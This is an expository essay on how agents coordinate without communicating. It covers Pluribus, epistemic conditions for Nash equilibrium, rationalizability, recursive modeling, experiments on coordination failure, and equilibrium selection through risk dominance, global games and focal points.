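In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies, and Pluribus won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. The copies could not deliberately collude against the human, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents or have information about who they are.

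The Pluribus experiments show that self-play and search can produce a winning strategy for six-player poker. Pluribus may not have found an equilibrium, because CFR isn't guaranteed to find one with more than two players, and the results don't establish that an equilibrium would have been useful.

### After Pluribus

*Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of AI and games, still names Pluribus as the success in multiplayer poker. Later results for other games are less clear. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested the program Solly at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, against veterans of the Wall Street version. Solly won 48% of 100 hands against single opponents. Against two humans, its average score was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.15, so luck could explain the lead. Exact solutions are still hard to compute even for tiny games. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer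 Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports that a recent exact method could not solve the full three-player version of Kuhn poker, a toy game, within 24 hours.

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that Pluribus succeeded because good players use only a part of the game in which poker is almost a collection of separate two-player zero-sum contests, where players lose little by using strategies from different equilibria. Texas hold'em is too large to check, so they tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. They trained strategies in separate runs of CFR+, a faster version of CFR, and fitted a set of two-player contests to the results. On average, the fitted payoffs were within 0.009 of the real ones, and no player could gain more than 0.004 by deviating in any one contest. By their theorem, a player who meets opponents from other training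 runs then loses at most 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 per hand compared with its result in training. The fit was much worse for a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on shared conventions. Pluribus's success is therefore weak evidence about games where agents have to match each other's choices.

Pluribus's real-time search also lacked a theoretical guarantee. In two-player zero-sum games, suitable methods can refine a blueprint during play without making it easier to exploit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved the first conditional version of this guarantee for three or more independent players. Their theorem limits how much a refinement can increase the most any one player could gain by deviating. A program can use this limit as a check, keeping the blueprint whenever the limit is too high. In three-player tests,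 unchecked refinements raised the possible gain beyond a small tolerance 80% of the time in Kuhn poker and 12% of the time in Leduc poker. The check rejected every harmful refinement, and it accepted 41% of the refinements from a standard method in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. The guarantee covers only deviations by one player, so a player can still lose heavily if two opponents change their strategies together or arrive with strategies from a different equilibrium.

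## What must agents know about each other?

When equilibria are not interchangeable, an agent needs some idea of what the others will do before it can choose its own strategy safely. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much agents would have to know about each other to be in equilibrium. In their terms, an agent knows something if it assigns probability 1 to it, and is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs.

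### Knowing what the others will do

If every agent is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their actions form a Nash equilibrium by definition, because each agent is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. The agents don't have to know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game in which Rowena picks the row and Colin picks the column:

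| | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player has one of several "types". A type consists of an action, which its letter indicates, and a set of beliefs about the other player's type. Three of them matter here:

| Type | Action | Belief about the other player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rowena's D₂ | D | Colin is d₁ or d₂, with equal probability |
| Colin's d₂ | d | Rowena is D₁ or D₂, with equal probability |
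| Colin's d₁ | d | Rowena is C₁ or D₂, with equal probability |

Suppose Rowena is type D₂ and Colin is type d₂. Rowena is certain that Colin will play d, because both types she considers possible play it, so her best response is D. For the same reason, Colin is certain that Rowena will play D, so his best response is d. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, but the worse of the two pure equilibria.

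But Rowena doesn't know that Colin is certain about her. She thinks there is an even chance that he is d₁, who expects her to play C half the time. She doesn't know that he is rational either, because d₁ makes a mistake by playing d, from which he expects only 0.5, when he would expect 1 from c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version of this example to correct a common belief that Nash equilibrium depends on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

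### Knowing what the others expect

Agents who choose at the same time rarely know each other's actions, so Aumann and Brandenburger's main theorems concern conjectures. With two agents, a conjecture is the set of probabilities that one agent assigns to the other's possible actions. An agent's mixed strategy here describes the other agent's uncertainty about its action, so neither agent has to randomise.

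Theorem A covers two agents. If both know each other's payoffs and conjectures, and know that both are rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This requires only mutual knowledge, meaning that each agent must know these things but neither has to know that the other knows them.

The proof starts with Colin, who knows that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him. His conjecture about her therefore gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses to her conjecture about him. The same argument applies to her conjecture, so the two conjectures satisfy Nash's condition for a mixed equilibrium.

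In the give-way game, suppose the northbound vehicle thinks the southbound one is equally likely to go or wait, and the southbound vehicle knows this. The northbound vehicle's best response is to wait. The southbound vehicle can work this out, so it is certain that the northbound one will wait, and it goes. But if the northbound vehicle knows this, it can't keep thinking that the southbound one is equally likely to go or wait. The only probabilities of going that are consistent with this reasoning are 0, 3/8 and 1, the ones in the game's three equilibria.

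Theorem A guarantees that the agents' conjectures form an equilibrium, but not that their actions do. If each vehicle thinks the other will go with probability 3/8, both actions are equally good for each of them, so both may go. In the passing-side game, each vehicle may think the other is equally likely to choose either side, and know that the other thinks the same. The two vehicles can then satisfy every condition of the theorem and still collide.

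### Three or more agents

With three agents, each agent's conjecture covers combinations of the other two agents' actions, which allows a new kind of error. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, can bet on the result. The bet pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, while declining it pays 2. In the game's only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt declines it.

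But suppose Matt thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the coins will match. He can believe this and still think that each of the other two is equally likely to show heads or tails, which is also what Rowena and Colin believe about each other. The bet is now worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players are rational and agree about what each individual will do, but their conjectures are not an equilibrium.

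Theorem B rules this out by adding two conditions. The agents must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge. Under these conditions, each agent has to treat the others' actions as independent, so Matt could not expect the coins to match more than half the time. All the agents then have the same conjecture about each agent, and these conjectures form an equilibrium.

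Aumann and Brandenburger show that neither condition can simply be dropped. Matt can still take the bet if the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior. He can also take it if there is a common prior but the players' knowledge of each other's conjectures stops at any finite level. Later work by Barelli, by Hellman, and by Bach and Tsakas somewhat weakened the common-knowledge requirement, according to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023).

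### Where could this knowledge come from?

The theorems assume that agents already know what the others will do or expect, which is the information a message would have given them. If the northbound vehicle could announce "I'm going", the southbound one would know enough to wait. Without messages, the vehicles need another source of that information, and the theorems don't provide one.

Aumann and Brandenburger agree that knowing what others will do is "undoubtedly a strong assumption". They give an example in which someone might at least know another person's conjecture. A car buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and what those statistics show, so she knows what he expects of her. They don't want to make too much of this example. It also depends on a record of earlier sales, much as Nash's mass-action interpretation depends on past play.

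According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have questioned since the 1980s why players would hold correct beliefs about each other's choices, since players in a simultaneous game choose without knowing what the others will do. One reply is that history or culture can supply correct beliefs from outside the game. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) asked whether players could arrive at a common prior by themselves. He proved that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of correct beliefs can contradict each other. The two are always consistent in two-player zero-sum games, but agents in those games have the least need to know each other's expectations.

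### What rationality alone delivers

If agents know only the game and that everyone is rational, they can rule out some actions but often not many. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently described the actions that remain, which are called rationalizable. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and that belief gives positive probability only to actions the others could justify in the same way, and so on without end.

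In the passing-side game, every action is rationalizable. The northbound vehicle can justify Left by expecting the southbound one to choose Left, which the southbound one would do if it expected Left from the northbound one. The same circular reasoning justifies Right. The northbound vehicle can therefore choose Left while the southbound one chooses Right, and they collide. Both are rational, believe the other is rational, and have made no error of logic, but each expected the wrong action from the other.

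Bernheim notes that with two agents, the rationalizable actions are the ones left after removing strictly dominated actions in rounds. In Cournot's game between the owners of mineral springs, only an output of 8/3 is left, so common knowledge of rationality and of the payoffs is enough for the owners to choose it. In the passing-side game, the give-way game and the stag hunt, no action is strictly dominated, so every action remains.

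Even when a game has only one equilibrium, rational agents may not play it. Bernheim gives an example in which two players, A and B, have four actions each. In the only equilibrium, both play their second action and get 3 each. But A could play its first action because it expects B to play its third. B would play its third if it expected A's third, A would play that if it expected B's first, and B would play that if it expected A's first. So the first and third actions are rationalizable for both players. If they stick to these and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, more than they get in the equilibrium. Agents can use a unique equilibrium to choose their actions only if they expect each other to play an equilibrium. Bernheim regards whether they will as a question "of psychology, not rationality".

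### Modelling the other agent instead

Some AI researchers concluded that an agent should form the best beliefs it can about the others and then maximise its own expected payoff, rather than look for an equilibrium. In 1995, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee set out a way to do this in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*. They had first developed it for robots in a nuclear reactor.

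In the Recursive Modeling Method, an agent has its own payoff table and one or more possible models of every other agent, with a probability for each model. A model can treat the other agent as rational, in which case it includes that agent's payoff table and its models of others. It can also treat the other agent as a mere object. When the modelling agent runs out of information, the nesting ends with a "No-Information" model, which gives every action equal probability. The agent then solves the deepest level first and works upwards.

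Their example has two robots and two observation points. Data from point 1 is worth 2 and data from point 2 is worth 4, and both robots benefit from whatever either collects. Robot 1 loses 1 by going to point 1 and 2 by going to point 2. Robot 2's losses are the other way round, but trees probably hide point 2 from it. Robot 1 assigns a 10% probability to robot 2 being able to see through them.

1. Robot 1 has no information about how robot 2 models it, so it supposes that robot 2 considers all of robot 1's visible options equally likely.
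2. If robot 2 can't see point 2, it expects 0 from going to point 1 and 1 from staying put, so it stays put. If it can see point 2, it goes there.
3. Robot 1 therefore expects robot 2 to stay put with probability 0.9 and to go to point 2 with probability 0.1.
4. Against that forecast, going to point 1 is worth 1.4 to robot 1, going to point 2 is worth 2, and staying put is worth 0.4. Robot 1 goes to point 2.

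This gives robot 1 a definite answer. *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2002) notes that if both robots knew the whole game, there would be more than one equilibrium, with different assignments of the points. But the answer depends on the forecast being right. If robot 2 can see through the trees after all, both robots go to point 2 and get 2 and 3, instead of the 5 each they would have got if robot 1 had gone to point 1.

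Gmytrasiewicz also tested the method in a simulated air defence task, in which two units, each with three interceptors, faced six missiles. Over 100 runs, pairs of units using recursive modelling did better than pairs of programs that ignored each other and pairs of human players. The humans were engineering students, and partners often targeted the same missiles. This is decent evidence that modelling a partner helps, but the test didn't include the more demanding comparison with a team that had an agreed rule for dividing the missiles.

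The method helps much less in the games that cause the most trouble here. In the passing-side game, a vehicle with no information about the other expects a payoff of 0.5 from either side. If it models the other as facing the same tie, the method again gives both sides equal probability, and adding more levels of modeling never breaks the tie.

In the give-way game, a vehicle's choice depends on how many levels of reasoning it uses. A vehicle that thinks the other acts at random will wait. A vehicle that models the other as reasoning this way expects it to wait, and so goes. With one more level, it expects the other to go, and so waits. If two vehicles stop at the same level, they will either both wait or both go. One will go while the other waits only if their levels happen to differ by one.

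Deeper models also require more computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the approach to agents that act repeatedly and observe the world imperfectly. They acknowledge that an agent must keep revising its models of others, and that with unlimited nesting only approximate solutions are computable in general. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) adds that beliefs nested two or more levels deep are not computable in general unless their complexity is restricted. The computation is more manageable when agents can fully observe the state of the world. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), which starts from an opponent that acts at random, it grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

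### Can shared code supply the knowledge?

Gmytrasiewicz developed recursive modelling for agents that share no protocol or convention. A designer who builds all the agents can avoid that situation by giving them the same program. For teams with a single shared goal, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe an existing approach that computes the best joint plan centrally and then distributes it to the agents.

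The same idea can work for agents with separate interests. Suppose every vehicle's program lists the pure equilibria of the give-way game in the same fixed order and picks the first, in which northbound traffic goes. Each vehicle knows its own direction and can predict the other's action by running the other's half of the program. Both then know each other's action, which is all that Aumann and Brandenburger's first observation requires. Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, reached a similar conclusion about reasoning in general. When there are several equilibria, no player can be certain what the others believe, but players who use the same theory to restrict the possibilities would eventually converge in their beliefs.

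For this to work, each vehicle must also have good reason to think the other is running the same program. Suppose that a fraction q of southbound vehicles run it and wait, while the rest come from another manufacturer and always go. For a northbound vehicle, going is worth 3q − 4(1 − q) = 7q − 4, and waiting is worth 1 − q. Going is better only if q is above 5/8, so if half the southbound vehicles come from the other manufacturer, a northbound vehicle does better to ignore its rule and wait.

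Agents that follow different rules can still fail to coordinate when they know each other's rules. Bernheim describes a New Yorker and a tourist who have to meet in the city without arranging a place. New Yorkers tend to go to one landmark and tourists to another, and if each knows the other's habit, it is no longer obvious where either should go. Two manufacturers that know each other's rules could have the same difficulty, because each might adapt to the other.

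Vehicles from one manufacturer can also fail to match. An update might change the order in which the program lists the equilibria, so that a northbound vehicle running the old version and a southbound one running the new version both go. Different data can have the same effect even when the code is identical. If the rule is that the vehicle nearer the passage goes first, small measurement errors can lead each vehicle to calculate that it is nearer. In the robot example, the two robots may not even be considering the same actions because of the trees. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also note that an agent's behaviour can depend on its processor speed and memory. A slower vehicle that runs out of time before finishing its calculation might fall back on an action that the faster vehicle did not predict.

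## What goes wrong when there are several equilibria?

Agents that cannot communicate may choose strategies from different equilibria. They may also be too alike to take the different roles that an equilibrium requires, or they may all settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Playing parts of different equilibria

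In the give-way game, each vehicle prefers the equilibrium in which it goes and the other waits. If both act on that preference, they both go and get −4 each. If each instead defers to the other's preference, they both wait and get 0.

Choosing between the equilibria at random is hardly better. Suppose each vehicle tosses its own coin to pick one of the two pure equilibria, then plays its part. Half the time the coins agree, and the vehicles get an average of 2 each. When the coins disagree, the vehicles are equally likely to both go or both wait. The expected payoff for each is therefore

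½ × 2 + ¼ × (−4) + ¼ × 0 = 0,

which is what they would get if neither ever moved. Nguyen, White and Nguyen (2023), in *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization*, point out that there are proven methods for finding an equilibrium, but no prescription for which one a player should use when there are several.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they want the same thing. Suppose two agents each get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same one of m equally good radio channels, and 0 otherwise. If they have no shared way to tell the channels apart, they can do no better than choose at random. The chance that both choose a particular channel is 1/m × 1/m, and there are m channels, so they match with probability 1/m. A fixed rule such as "take the first channel on the list" gives the same probability if each agent's list is in its own arbitrary order.

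With two channels, the two agents match half the time, and with ten they match one time in ten. Matching is much harder with more agents, because the chance that n agents all choose the same one of m channels is (1/m)ⁿ⁻¹. Ten agents with ten channels would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

Agents that play repeatedly can settle on one equilibrium if they see some of what the others did. *Self-organization in a distributed coordination game through heuristic rules* (Agarwal, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2018) simulates N agents who all want to end up in the same restaurant, out of N equally good ones. Under the simplest rule, each agent compares the crowd at its current restaurant with the crowd at another one picked at random, and moves if the other crowd is at least as large. Eventually all the agents end up in one restaurant, and only chance determines which. This takes about 8N rounds,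 or roughly 8,000 for a thousand agents.

The 1/m result holds only when the options are indistinguishable. If the channels have numbers that both agents can read, a rule such as "use the lowest number" works every time, provided both use it.

### Identical agents that need different roles

Two vehicles that run the same program on the same inputs do the same thing. This helps in the passing-side game, where a program that always returns Left is safe, but not in the give-way game, where one vehicle has to go while the other waits.

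Crawford (1991) compares two road games in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. In Confrontation, two drivers who meet head-on each get a payoff of 1 if both keep left or both keep right. In Intersection, they each get 1 if one goes and the other stops. Traditional game theory treats these as the same game, because relabelling one driver's actions turns either into the other. But in a large population of drivers who cannot tell their roles apart, everyone ends up keeping to the same side in Confrontation, while in Intersection half the drivers go and half stop, so drivers who meet succeed only half the time.

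To prove that identical agents always have a symmetric equilibrium, Nash reused the revision rule from his existence theorem. The rule treats agents in identical positions identically, so two vehicles that start with the same probability of going still share one after the revision. In the give-way game, the shared probability that the rule leaves unchanged is the 3/8 of the mixed equilibrium, which is costly:

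| Outcome | Probability | Average payoff per vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go | 9/64 | −4 |
| Both wait | 25/64 | 0 |
| One goes, one waits | 30/64 | 2 |
| **Overall** | | **0.375** |

In either pure equilibrium the vehicles average 2, which is 1.625 more than each gets in the symmetric equilibrium. Most of that gap would remain even if a single owner chose one program for both vehicles and didn't require it to be an equilibrium. The best such program has each vehicle go a quarter of the time, and gives each an average of only 0.5.

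The loss also grows with the damage a collision does. If a collision gives each vehicle −c instead of −4, the probability that a vehicle goes in the symmetric equilibrium and its expected payoff are both 3/(c + 4). With c = 100, each vehicle goes about 3% of the time and has an expected payoff of about 0.03. Collisions become very rare, but both vehicles wait 94% of the time, so hardly any get through. The average payoff in the pure equilibria is still 2, because no collisions happen there.

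Larger groups have more roles to fill. If ten identical robots each pick one of ten loading bays at random, they all pick different bays about once in 2,750 attempts. On average, they leave three or four bays empty while some robots queue at the others.

Learning doesn't necessarily help identical agents. Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems* gives an example in which two learners play a divergence game, where they gain by choosing different actions. Each counts how often the other has chosen A and B, and plays its best response to those counts. Both begin with a count of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so each expects B and chooses A. The counts are now 2 and 1.5, so each expects A and chooses B. They keep switching at the same time forever and get the worst payoff every round, whereas two agents choosing at random would succeed half the time. Vidal notes that designers often make learning agents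 act randomly now and then to break such loops.

People have trouble with these games too. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students play Chicken, which has the same structure as the give-way game, ten times against changing opponents. In its pure equilibria one player gets 80 points and the other gets 50, and each point was worth a 1% chance of winning a dollar. Without messages or information about their opponents, the students reached one of these equilibria 47.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Half the students always chose a row of the payoff table and half always chose a column, so they could have followed a rule such as "the row player gets 80", but the result gives no sign that they did.

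The results are similar in the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to do the same thing but each prefers a different option. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested this game in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*. Pairs coordinated 41% of the time without messages and 95% of the time when one player could announce a plan, according to Crawford (1998) in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

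### Settling on a worse equilibrium

Agents may also coordinate on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. In the stag hunt, both hunters prefer Stag-Stag, and each can see that the other does too. If one of them thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability p, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 4p, while hunting the hare has 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The stag is better only if p is above 2/3. A hunter who puts the chance at 60% should therefore hunt the hare, even though he understands the game.

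Crawford calls this kind of doubt, about what other players will do rather than about the rules or payoffs, strategic uncertainty. It can reinforce itself, since one hunter may expect the other to choose the hare only because he thinks the other is unsure what he will do.

The best-known evidence comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played what is in effect a stag hunt with many hunters. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned

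$0.60 + $0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (the student's own effort).

After each round the students learned only what the lowest effort had been. The payoffs for three of the seven effort levels were:

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Every outcome in which all the students choose the same effort is an equilibrium. Each student earns $1.30, the most anyone can earn, if they all choose effort 7, but only $0.70 if they all choose effort 1. The students' first choices varied widely, but their efforts then fell quickly. Crawford recounts that 72% of the students reached effort 1 within ten rounds.

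The students did understand their incentives. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never reduce a student's earnings, 84% chose 7 at once and 96% did so by the fifth round. When they brought the cost back, 84% of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Group size explains much of this. Suppose each of the other students independently chooses 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is above 50%. This requires p to be above 50% with one partner and above 95% in a group of 15.

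Pairs with the same payoffs did much better if they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% of students reached effort 7 within seven rounds, but when students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. A student with a fixed partner can choose 7 to encourage the partner to follow, but this makes less sense with a partner who is about to leave.

In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so one cautious person could no longer ruin the result for everyone. Groups of nine converged almost completely on their first-round median. They no longer fell to the lowest effort, but they didn't reach the best equilibrium.

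Failures also occur with only two players. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1987), an early version of a study published in 1990, Ross, Cooper and colleagues gave pairs of players three actions each. Two of the actions formed a stag hunt. The third was cooperative, but a self-interested player always had a better option. With practice, players settled on an equilibrium, but not always the better one. Changing the payoffs of the cooperative action could change which equilibrium they chose, even though no equilibrium included that action. The researchers attribute this to players initially allowing for some chance that their opponent will cooperate anyway.

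*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a simpler stag hunt. The safe action always paid 800, while the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. A player should take the risk only if the other is more than 80% likely to take it too. According to Crawford's survey, players in this group's stag hunt experiments almost never reached the better equilibrium when they couldn't send messages.

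That result is extreme. In the stag hunt that Duffy and Feltovich used, the threshold was 75%, and students who played without messages took the risky action 61% of the time. Even so, they matched their partner's action only 51% of the time, about as often as they would have by choosing independently at that rate.

### What restores coordination

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments that followed and judged that such failures are probably unusual, both in experiments and in everyday life. Players choose the better equilibrium more often when the safe action pays less, when they lose less by making a mistake, when groups are smaller and when partners stay together. In one study, 60% of players with a fixed partner took the risky action in the first round, compared with 30% of those who expected to change partners.

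Some remedies need no messages. Coordination failures disappeared in two studies that charged players to take part, one through an auction and the other through a fixed fee. This makes sense if the price is higher than the payoff from the worse equilibrium, because anyone who accepts it must be hoping for something better, and the other players can work this out.

In a 2000 study, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight play 75 two-player stag hunts in a row. The payoff of the safe action changed every round, and the researchers scrambled the labels so players couldn't simply repeat an earlier action. In the harder games, where the safe action paid more than half as much as the better equilibrium, players chose the risky action 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten. They seem to have learned a general principle, to go for the equilibrium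 that is best for both players, and to have learned that the others were following it too.

Large groups have the most trouble coordinating. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, reports that groups that start out large never coordinate efficiently in these minimum-effort experiments. Large groups can succeed if they started small and slowly added members who know the group's history. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, found that large groups also do well when people can leave a group and groups can merge. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* studied a simulated bank run and found that, when the better option was risky enough, the behavior of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups.

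Devetag and Ortmann's optimistic conclusion is fair for people who meet repeatedly or can talk. But most of the remedies they review work by giving players a shared history, a message or a less risky game, and strangers who meet once at a one-lane passage may have none of these.

### What better reasoning could cure

Better reasoning could keep agents from settling on a worse equilibrium only if they all reasoned that they should choose the one the payoff table shows is best for everyone, and expected the others to reason the same way. Suppose one student in a group of 15 is certain that effort 7 is the right choice, but each of the others will choose it with probability 90% and otherwise choose 1. The chance that all 14 choose 7 is only 23%, so the student expects about $0.37 from effort 7 and $0.70 from effort 1. The better he is at predicting the others, the more clearly he sees that he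 should choose 1. Crawford notes that players who learn to anticipate the drift towards low effort don't escape it, and if anything it gets stronger.

Reasoning can prevent a mismatch only if something both agents can observe favours one equilibrium. If two agents share no way of telling ten channels apart, they have a one-in-ten chance of choosing the same one, however much computing power they have. More computing power doesn't help two identical vehicles at the passage either, because whatever one concludes, the other concludes too. They need a difference they can both see, such as their direction of travel or a traffic light, and a rule that determines which of them it favours.

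## Can a shared rule for choosing among equilibria replace communication?

Two vehicles that apply the same equilibrium-selection rule to the same facts choose the same equilibrium without sending a message. Game theorists first looked for rules that use only the payoff table, because agents who know the game already share that information.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the two best-known rules in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One is to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt this is Stag-Stag, where each hunter gets 4, compared with 2 at Hare-Hare and about 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

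The other rule is to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is safer when each agent is unsure what the other will do. In a game with two agents and two actions each, the agents can find it by calculating what each would lose by switching alone from each pure equilibrium, then multiplying the two losses for that equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

| Equilibrium | First hunter's loss | Second hunter's loss | Product |
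| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag-Stag** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| **Hare-Hare** | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 |

Hare-Hare is therefore risk-dominant. A quicker test, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, is roughly to ask what an agent should do if it thinks the other's actions are equally likely. Hunting stag is then worth 2 on average and hunting hare 2.5, so the agent should hunt hare. Stag is worth hunting only if the other agent's chance of hunting it too is at least 2/3.

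The two rules conflict here, and a hunter who follows payoff dominance gets nothing if the other follows risk dominance. The hunters therefore need to follow the same rule as well as know the same payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi dropped it from a revised theory he published in 1995.

Agents also need to know each other's payoffs to apply either rule. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two wireless users each pick one of two channels. The game has two equilibria, and both users prefer the one that gives them 6 and 4 megabits per second. But each user knows only its own payoffs, so in the researchers' algorithm the users exchange payoff information at every step to find the best equilibrium.

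### How slight uncertainty favours the safe choice

Agents may reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without adopting a rule that selects it, as van Damme and Carlsson showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each agent observes them with a small, separate error.

Suppose the size of the stag varies, so that hunting it adds t to a hunter's payoff, where t can be negative. The stag hunt used so far has t = 0. Hunting the stag yields 1 + t more than hunting the hare if the other hunter also hunts the stag, and t − 2 more if he hunts the hare.

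1. If t is above 2, the stag is better whatever the other hunter does. If t is below −1, the hare is.
2. A hunter who observes a value just under 2 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other observed a value above 2 and will hunt the stag. At even odds, the stag's advantage is the average of 1 + t and t − 2, which is t − ½. That is about 1.5 here, so he hunts the stag too.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so the same argument applies to slightly lower values, and then to lower ones still. It stops when t − ½ reaches zero.
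4. Starting from −1, the same reasoning extends the range in which they hunt the hare up to ½.

Each hunter therefore hunts the stag if he observes a value above ½ and the hare if it is lower. If the true value is 0 and the errors are small, both hunt the hare. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in all two-agent, two-action games, as the errors shrink towards zero, removing dominated strategies in rounds forces the agents to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

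Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to games with any number of agents and actions, provided that higher actions by some agents make higher actions more attractive to the rest. One strategy profile still survives, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. Two robots with different sensors might therefore need to know each other's sensors in some detail to predict the outcome.

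This is the closest that reasoning alone comes to selecting an equilibrium in the stag hunt, and it selects the worse one. It also requires each hunter to trust the other's reasoning through many rounds of inference.

### Why payoffs cannot separate Left from Right

A rule that depends only on payoffs cannot choose either pure equilibrium of the passing-side game. Suppose the rule reads the payoff table and returns Left-Left. If both vehicles swap the names "Left" and "Right", the table stays the same and the rule returns Left-Left again, but this now means the other side of the road. The choice of side would therefore depend on the names as well as the payoffs. The rule can choose only the mixed equilibrium, in which the vehicles pass safely half the time.

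Slight errors in observing the payoffs don't help either. If one side might be slightly better for passing, each vehicle should pick the side that looks better to it. When the two sides are equally good, each vehicle's choice depends only on its own error, so their choices again match half the time.

The give-way game has the same problem, except that the vehicles are interchangeable instead of the actions. In the equilibrium where the northbound vehicle goes, it would lose 3 by switching alone and the southbound one would lose 5, so the product of the losses is 15. The other equilibrium has the same product. Harsanyi and Selten accepted this consequence, and their theory selects the mixed equilibrium in symmetric games like these.

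A difference in payoffs can break the tie. If the northbound vehicle is an ambulance that gets 5 from going first instead of 3, the product for the equilibrium in which it goes first rises to 5 × 5 = 25, while the product for the other equilibrium stays at 15. Risk dominance then selects the equilibrium in which the ambulance goes first, provided the other driver knows that it is an ambulance. Between two ordinary vehicles the tie remains, and the drivers need something outside the payoff table to break it.

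### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate by using the details that game theorists leave out. He used the term "focal point" for an option that people converge on because it stands out. In his best-known example, strangers must meet in New York City without arranging a place or time. According to the American Economic Association, they would wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

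*Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997) describes two more of Schelling's informal tests. When people had to match each other on heads or tails, a majority chose heads, although nothing makes heads logically better. When they had to match on a positive whole number, two-fifths chose 1. People who wrote down a number without having to match anyone gave a wide variety of answers. Schelling's explanation was that many numbers could be a favourite, but only one is the smallest.

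Later work, such as *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), used controlled experiments. The researchers asked people to name a car manufacturer, a mountain or a year, and rewarded some of them for giving the same answer as a partner. According to Janssen, two randomly chosen participants who were trying to match had a 0.80 chance of giving the same answer for car manufacturers, 0.79 for mountains and 0.51 for years. People who were not trying to match gave the same answer much less often, so the matching players were not just writing down the first thing that came to mind.

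A match rate of 0.80 means that about 89% of the players named the most popular manufacturer. That rate is remarkably high for strangers answering an open-ended question, but it would be far too low for road safety, because one pair of vehicles in five would fail to pass each other.

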